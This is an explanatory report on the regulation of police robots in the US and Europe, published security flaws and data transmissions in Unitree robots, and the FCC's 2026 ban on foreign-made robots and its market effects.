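Police comply less well once a policy is in place. San Francisco's police produced no annual report in 2023, according to Dean Preston, a supervisor quoted by 48 Hills (2024), and published one the next year only after he formally demanded it. The 2025 report lists $1,445 for maintaining all 17 robots but lists no personnel or training costs, although the law requires both. It reports no complaints and no violations, but the police checked for violations themselves. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors approved it 11 to 0 on 30 June 2026, according to the board's *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2026).

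The law requires state police agencies to write a policy, but not to get an elected body's approval or publish annual reports. It doesn't cover federal agencies such as ICE. A lawyer might also argue that a robot repeating a recorded patrol on its own is not "remotely piloted", though a city could close that gap by adding the robot to its own list.

### Cities, states and Europe

Some cities also regulate surveillance equipment. San Diego's ordinance covers any device that collects or analyses sound, images, location or heat, and requires the police to report on such devices every year, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report*. A robot dog fits that definition. Ordinances like this cover a robot's cameras, which rules about weapons do not.

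Voters can tighten or loosen these rules. In 2024 San Francisco voters passed a measure that lets police use many kinds of new technology without the supervisors' approval, though the state law still applies. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, argue that the department's use of drones has since gone beyond its written policy and escaped city and state oversight. The same could happen with ground robots if police used them as often.

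A 2018 federal law bars people from arming drones without permission from the aviation regulator, and by 2023 seven states had their own rules on armed drones. Most measures on armed ground robots are still bills. Guariglia (EFF, November 2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that no laws protect Americans from police using armed drones and robots, which is nearly right for ground robots but too strong for drones.

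| Proposal | Would it stop police from arming robots? |
|---|---|
| New York City, 2021 | Yes |
| New York State, 2025 | No, it exempts police |
| Montana | Yes, the ban covers local police |
| Massachusetts, 2025–26 | Partly, with exceptions for bombs and imminent threats |

Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) describes the first of these and presents it as a model for other governments. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes the New York State and Montana bills.

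The Massachusetts bill went furthest in 2026. The state's House passed it by 155 votes to 1, and in June it was waiting in a Senate committee, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). People who illegally arm robots would face 18 months to five years in prison. Police would need a warrant to send a robot anywhere an officer would need one (Athol Daily News, 2026), and would have to report regularly on their use of robots. That would put the Policing Project's main proposal into law. But the bill's exception for imminent threats might well have allowed the Dallas killing, so the bill is much stricter on searches than on force.

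Where no law restricts arming robots, the limits depend partly on manufacturers. Some robot makers have promised not to arm their machines, but they can change their policies. In June 2026 EFF highlighted remarks by Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, a large supplier of police drones. Bry said the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones, and called such bans "ultimately misguided".

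The European Union restricts police face recognition more than the United States does, but it has no general rule on armed police robots. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or tracing suspects in serious crimes. To use an exception, police need approval from a judge or an independent authority, and their country must already have passed a law allowing such searches. The ban covers cameras on robots as well as fixed cameras. A separate EU directive requires police to set time limits for keeping personal data. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights govern police use of force, and the Convention allows police to kill only when it is "absolutely necessary".

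### How people respond

The public's reaction to police robots is visible in politics but harder to measure. Protesters helped overturn San Francisco's lethal policy within a week, and New York dropped its first Digidog after a backlash. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (October 2026) described routine local hearings turning into heated arguments over surveillance, though people who attend hearings usually care strongly already. San Francisco's 2024 vote suggests more support, but those who voted for the measure were not voting on robots alone.

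A police robot's shape may matter as much as what it does. Isaacs and colleagues note that police dogs have a painful history for many Black Americans, from the pursuit of escaped slaves to attacks on civil rights marchers in Birmingham, Alabama. A robot that walks like a dog and has a dog's name can remind people of that history even when it only carries a camera. A tracked robot avoids this association, but one built like a small tank may look as if it belongs to an occupying army.

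To separate these reactions, researchers could show large random groups the same house search carried out by an officer, a tracked robot or a quadruped, with and without a warrant, and ask each group whether the search was fair. If the warrant mattered more than the machine, police could win more trust by changing their rules than by changing the robot's appearance. Chula Vista tried to build trust in a similar way before it started its drone programme. It held town halls, published its draft policy for comment and promised to put flight data online, which Isaacs and colleagues say is exceedingly rare.

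## Security flaws and the ban on foreign-made robots

The rules on police robots assume that only the police receive what a robot films, maps and hears. Other people may receive this data too if the robot's software has a flaw or sends data to its maker. In July 2026 the United States barred new foreign-made robots from its civilian market, largely because of this risk. The flaws are real, but the ban depends on where a robot is made, not on how secure it is.

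### Why a robot is a security problem

A hacked quadruped can show an intruder more than a hacked security camera because it can walk from room to room. If a tactical team sends a robot into a house where a gunman is hiding, someone who has secretly taken control of it could see where the officers are standing or stop the robot in a doorway. At an air base, a hacker could learn the patrol route and the gaps in it. A hacker could also use a 50 kg robot to knock people over, or an armed one to shoot them.

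A robot is also a computer on its owner's network, so an intruder who controls it may be able to reach other machines in the police station or laboratory. Keeping the robot off the internet reduces the danger, but the robot then misses automatic security updates, and its operator still needs a radio link.

Owners are harder to protect from a robot's maker than from strangers, because the updates that fix security flaws also let the maker change the robot's software. American officials worry most about Chinese makers because a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to support state intelligence work.

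### What researchers found in Unitree's robots

In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog, came with a remote access service that Unitree had not told owners about. Anyone with the right key could use it to reach Go1s around the world, including some at American universities. Unitree replied that intruders had illegally obtained the key to another company's service, that it had shut the service down, and that its newer robots were not affected. Companies often use such services for customer support, so this may have been carelessness rather than spying, but owners could not protect themselves from a connection they didn't know about.

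In September 2025 the researchers Makris and Finisterre disclosed a wireless flaw in newer Unitree quadrupeds and humanoids, including the Go2 and G1, that could give a person nearby full control of the robot. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of six makes of robot, traces the flaw to a single secret key that Unitree had built into its robots for setting up their Bluetooth connection, which exposed the whole fleet. The researchers also warned that a compromised robot could pass the attack on to others nearby. They had contacted Unitree in May and went public after the company stopped answering. Unitree then said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users soon.

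The same month, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that a G1 humanoid sent a report to outside servers every five minutes without telling the operator. They had examined its software, worked out part of its encryption and recorded its network traffic over several sessions. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a longer account of the tests, places the servers in China's network and says that the robot connected to them within seconds of starting up. The same system could also receive commands and software updates.

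The reports included the robot's battery level, joint positions and movements. Such data shows when a robot is in use but not what it is looking at, and many connected products send similar data to their makers. Audio would be much more sensitive, and according to the 2026 survey, the G1 also repeatedly captured it for distant servers. The researchers argue that the G1 breaks European data protection law, which requires a legal basis for collecting personal data and notice to the people concerned. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government has used either the data or the flaws.

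Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran an AI program on the G1 that scouted other computers and prepared an attack on them, with Unitree's cloud servers as one possible target. The test shows why a robot inside a building can endanger the network there. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that develops the AI security software the paper recommends as a defence. That is a reason to be cautious about the recommendation, but much less of a reason to doubt the traffic measurements, which other laboratories can repeat on their own G1s.

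The same researchers called the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, so Unitree's competitors may have serious problems that have had less scrutiny. The survey describes Spot as the widely accepted benchmark for quadruped security. But it reports that in October 2025 Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, disclosed several significant flaws in the Vision 60, the American robot that patrols air bases.

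### How the ban works

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can keep a robot off the American market because nearly all electronic devices give off radio waves and need its approval before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that national security officials consider an unacceptable risk, and it can't give new approvals to anything on the list. The list at first covered equipment from specific companies, such as Huawei. Since December 2025 it has also included whole categories of foreign-made goods, first drones and then routers.

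On 28 July 2026 the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. A group of federal agencies convened by the White House had sent it a formal finding the day before, which legally required the commission to act. In the finding, quoted in the FCC's notice (FCC, 2026), the agencies warned that hostile actors could use such robots to "surveil Americans" or could "remotely commandeer the robots". They also said that relying on foreign robots made American supply chains vulnerable, which is a concern about industry rather than hacking.

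A fact sheet from the FCC (2026) defines the devices as "mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds". The law firm Wiley gives the full definition in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). The robot must move on the ground, work at a distance from its operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. It must also have a sensor, a network connection above a modest speed, and software that controls its movement or data collection. The definition excludes drones, road vehicles, underwater robots, medical devices and fixed factory arms. It can cover wheeled and tracked robots, so a new Canadian bomb disposal robot would probably need special permission too.

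A robot counts as "foreign-produced" if it fails the government's Buy American test for an American product. To pass, it generally has to be made in the United States, with American parts making up more than 65% of the cost of all its parts, a share that rises to 75% in 2029. A robot that an American company assembles in Ohio from Chinese motors and batteries could therefore be on the list. South Korean ownership does not in itself put Boston Dynamics on the list, because the test does not depend on the producer's nationality.

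A maker of foreign robots can apply for a conditional approval, which only the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) can grant. The maker must disclose its ownership and supply chain and submit a plan to start or expand manufacturing in the United States. The department therefore decides which new foreign robots universities, warehouses and police forces may buy.

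The ban is narrower than AP's headline, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026), implies. Shops can still import and sell models that the FCC approved earlier, and owners can keep using theirs. Makers may update the software of approved models until at least the start of 2029, but they need a waiver to change the hardware. Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* reports that the FCC granted the first such waiver for a robot in October. The listing doesn't affect federal agencies.

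| Robot | What security researchers reported | Effect of the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 and Go2 | Wireless flaw; the G1 also sent data to China | Approved versions stay on sale |
| Vision 60, American | Several significant flaws | None, if it passes the Buy American test |
| A new version of the Swiss ANYmal | Nothing yet | Kept out without a conditional approval |

The ban does little about the robots in which researchers have found flaws. It works better against the danger that manufacturers themselves pose, because a security test passed today can't show whether next year's software update will be safe. But a rule aimed only at that danger could have named Chinese companies or required robots to work without contacting their manufacturers.

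### The House clause

Congress was working on a separate ban for the armed forces. Section 163 of the U.S. House of Representatives' version of the annual defence bill, *H. R. 8800* (2026), would have stopped the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to "foreign adversaries" such as China, Russia and Iran, according to Chen's South China Morning Post report, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*. The House passed the bill on 22 July, six days before the FCC acted.

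The clause was narrower than the GUARD Act, an earlier proposal by Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. That bill would have required officials to consider both humanoids and robot dogs from China for the Covered List. The FCC's decision achieved most of what Moolenaar wanted without a vote in Congress.

Section 163 had not become law by 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the bill. In the House's copy, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), neither the procurement title, where Section 163 had been, nor the research title contains a clause on humanoids. The negotiators either dropped the clause or moved it to another part of the bill. The negotiated text still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

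The clause would also not have covered the Chinese robots the US Army is known to have sought, which were Unitree robot dogs for research. Without the clause, federal agencies can legally buy a new Chinese model that a county sheriff can't, though Buy American rules complicate such purchases. The FCC ban is justified on national security grounds but does not apply to the Pentagon, because a different agency manages the federal government's use of radio.

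### What a police force can still buy

In December 2026, American police forces can buy nearly all the robots they could buy in June. Unitree said in its updated prospectus that its main existing products remain authorised for sale in the United States (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). Some states and grant programmes may have stricter rules.

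| What the police want | Can they buy it? |
|---|---|
| Spot, Vision 60 or another robot that passes the Buy American test | Yes |
| A Chinese model approved before 28 July 2026 | Yes, with software updates until at least 2029 |
| A new Chinese, Swiss or Canadian model | Only if the Pentagon approves it |

Most of the forces known to use robot dogs have Spot, usually paid for with grants, seized money or gifts, so the ban changes little for them. It matters more to small forces that can't get such money. A Spot cost about $100,000 in 2025, while the average Unitree quadruped sold for about $4,500. Most of Unitree's robot dogs are much smaller and can't do everything Spot can, but a small force might only want a robot that can carry a camera up stairs. It can still buy one of the approved models, but as these age and disappear from shops, its choice will narrow to expensive robots, drones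 and small throwable robots.

Larger American sales should lower prices, but not by enough to close that gap. Suppose the price falls by 15% each time a maker's total output doubles, a fairly typical rate for manufactured goods. After *d* doublings, the price is

P = $100,000 × 0.85^d

Boston Dynamics had about 2,000 Spots in operation in 2025. If it built 16,000, which is three doublings, the price would fall to about $61,000. Reaching $4,500 would take 19 doublings, or about a billion robots. An American company that wanted to replace the cheap Chinese robot dog would have to design a smaller and simpler robot, and the ban gives it more reason to try. The ban also lets existing makers keep their prices high, because they no longer have to compete with new Chinese models.

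### Protectionism and research

Beijing accused the United States of protectionism, AP reported. The accusation has some basis, since the rule covers friendly countries as well as China, and makers that want an exemption have to promise to manufacture in the United States. But the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that the rule is widely understood to target China, and the documented data from the G1 went there. The official finding cites both security and supply chains, and both are probably real reasons for the rule.

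American competitors welcomed the policy. In the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of supportive statements, Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics praised the commission for a policy "in support of the domestic robotics industry" and said that foreign robots were now "essentially banned from the US market".

Researchers have the most to lose from the restrictions. Chinese analysts told Ma, of the state-owned Global Times, that the restrictions could slow American robotics research. Despite the source, the worry is reasonable because American laboratories use so many Unitree robots. A programmable G1 costs about $60,000, while buying a Digit, the American warehouse humanoid, and running it for three years would cost about $328,000. A laboratory could buy five G1s for less. With five robots, students can work in parallel, and research can continue if one robot is damaged in a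 fall.

The loss will be gradual, because American laboratories can still buy the approved G1. They may also be able to import the newest Chinese robots, which are unapproved, for research under existing FCC exceptions, though operating them is subject to separate limits. Wiley reports that the FCC has proposed cutting the number of covered devices that can be imported this way from 4,000 to 40. Forty is plenty for one university laboratory, but AI companies that want several hundred humanoids to record training data could lose a cheap source of it.

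### Do the bans push makers towards defence?

The FCC's ban protects American makers from competition only for civilian, state and local customers. Federal agencies can still buy Chinese robots, so the ban gives American makers no advantage with the Pentagon. If it changes their plans at all, it should draw them towards selling to factories, warehouses and police forces. Section 163 would have protected them in the military market, but only for humanoids, and the Pentagon has bought few of those.

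Boston Dynamics and Agility already sell mainly to civilian industry, so neither needs to turn to the armed forces now that a Chinese rival has left the market. Many of the customers who can no longer get new Chinese robots are universities and hobbyists, and most of them can't afford American ones.

The military share of the American market could still rise as civilian sales fall. If customers buy 900 robots a year for civilian use and 100 for military use, and the ban eventually halves civilian purchases, the military share rises from 10% to 18%. An investor might mistake that for growing military demand.

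The requirement for American parts may have more influence on makers. A start-up that can't yet meet the Buy American test has to ask the Pentagon, which may also be a potential customer, for permission to sell its robots to civilians. That gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the department, and perhaps to choose suppliers that also suit military contracts. A military order could then help pay for the American factory it needs for civilian sales.
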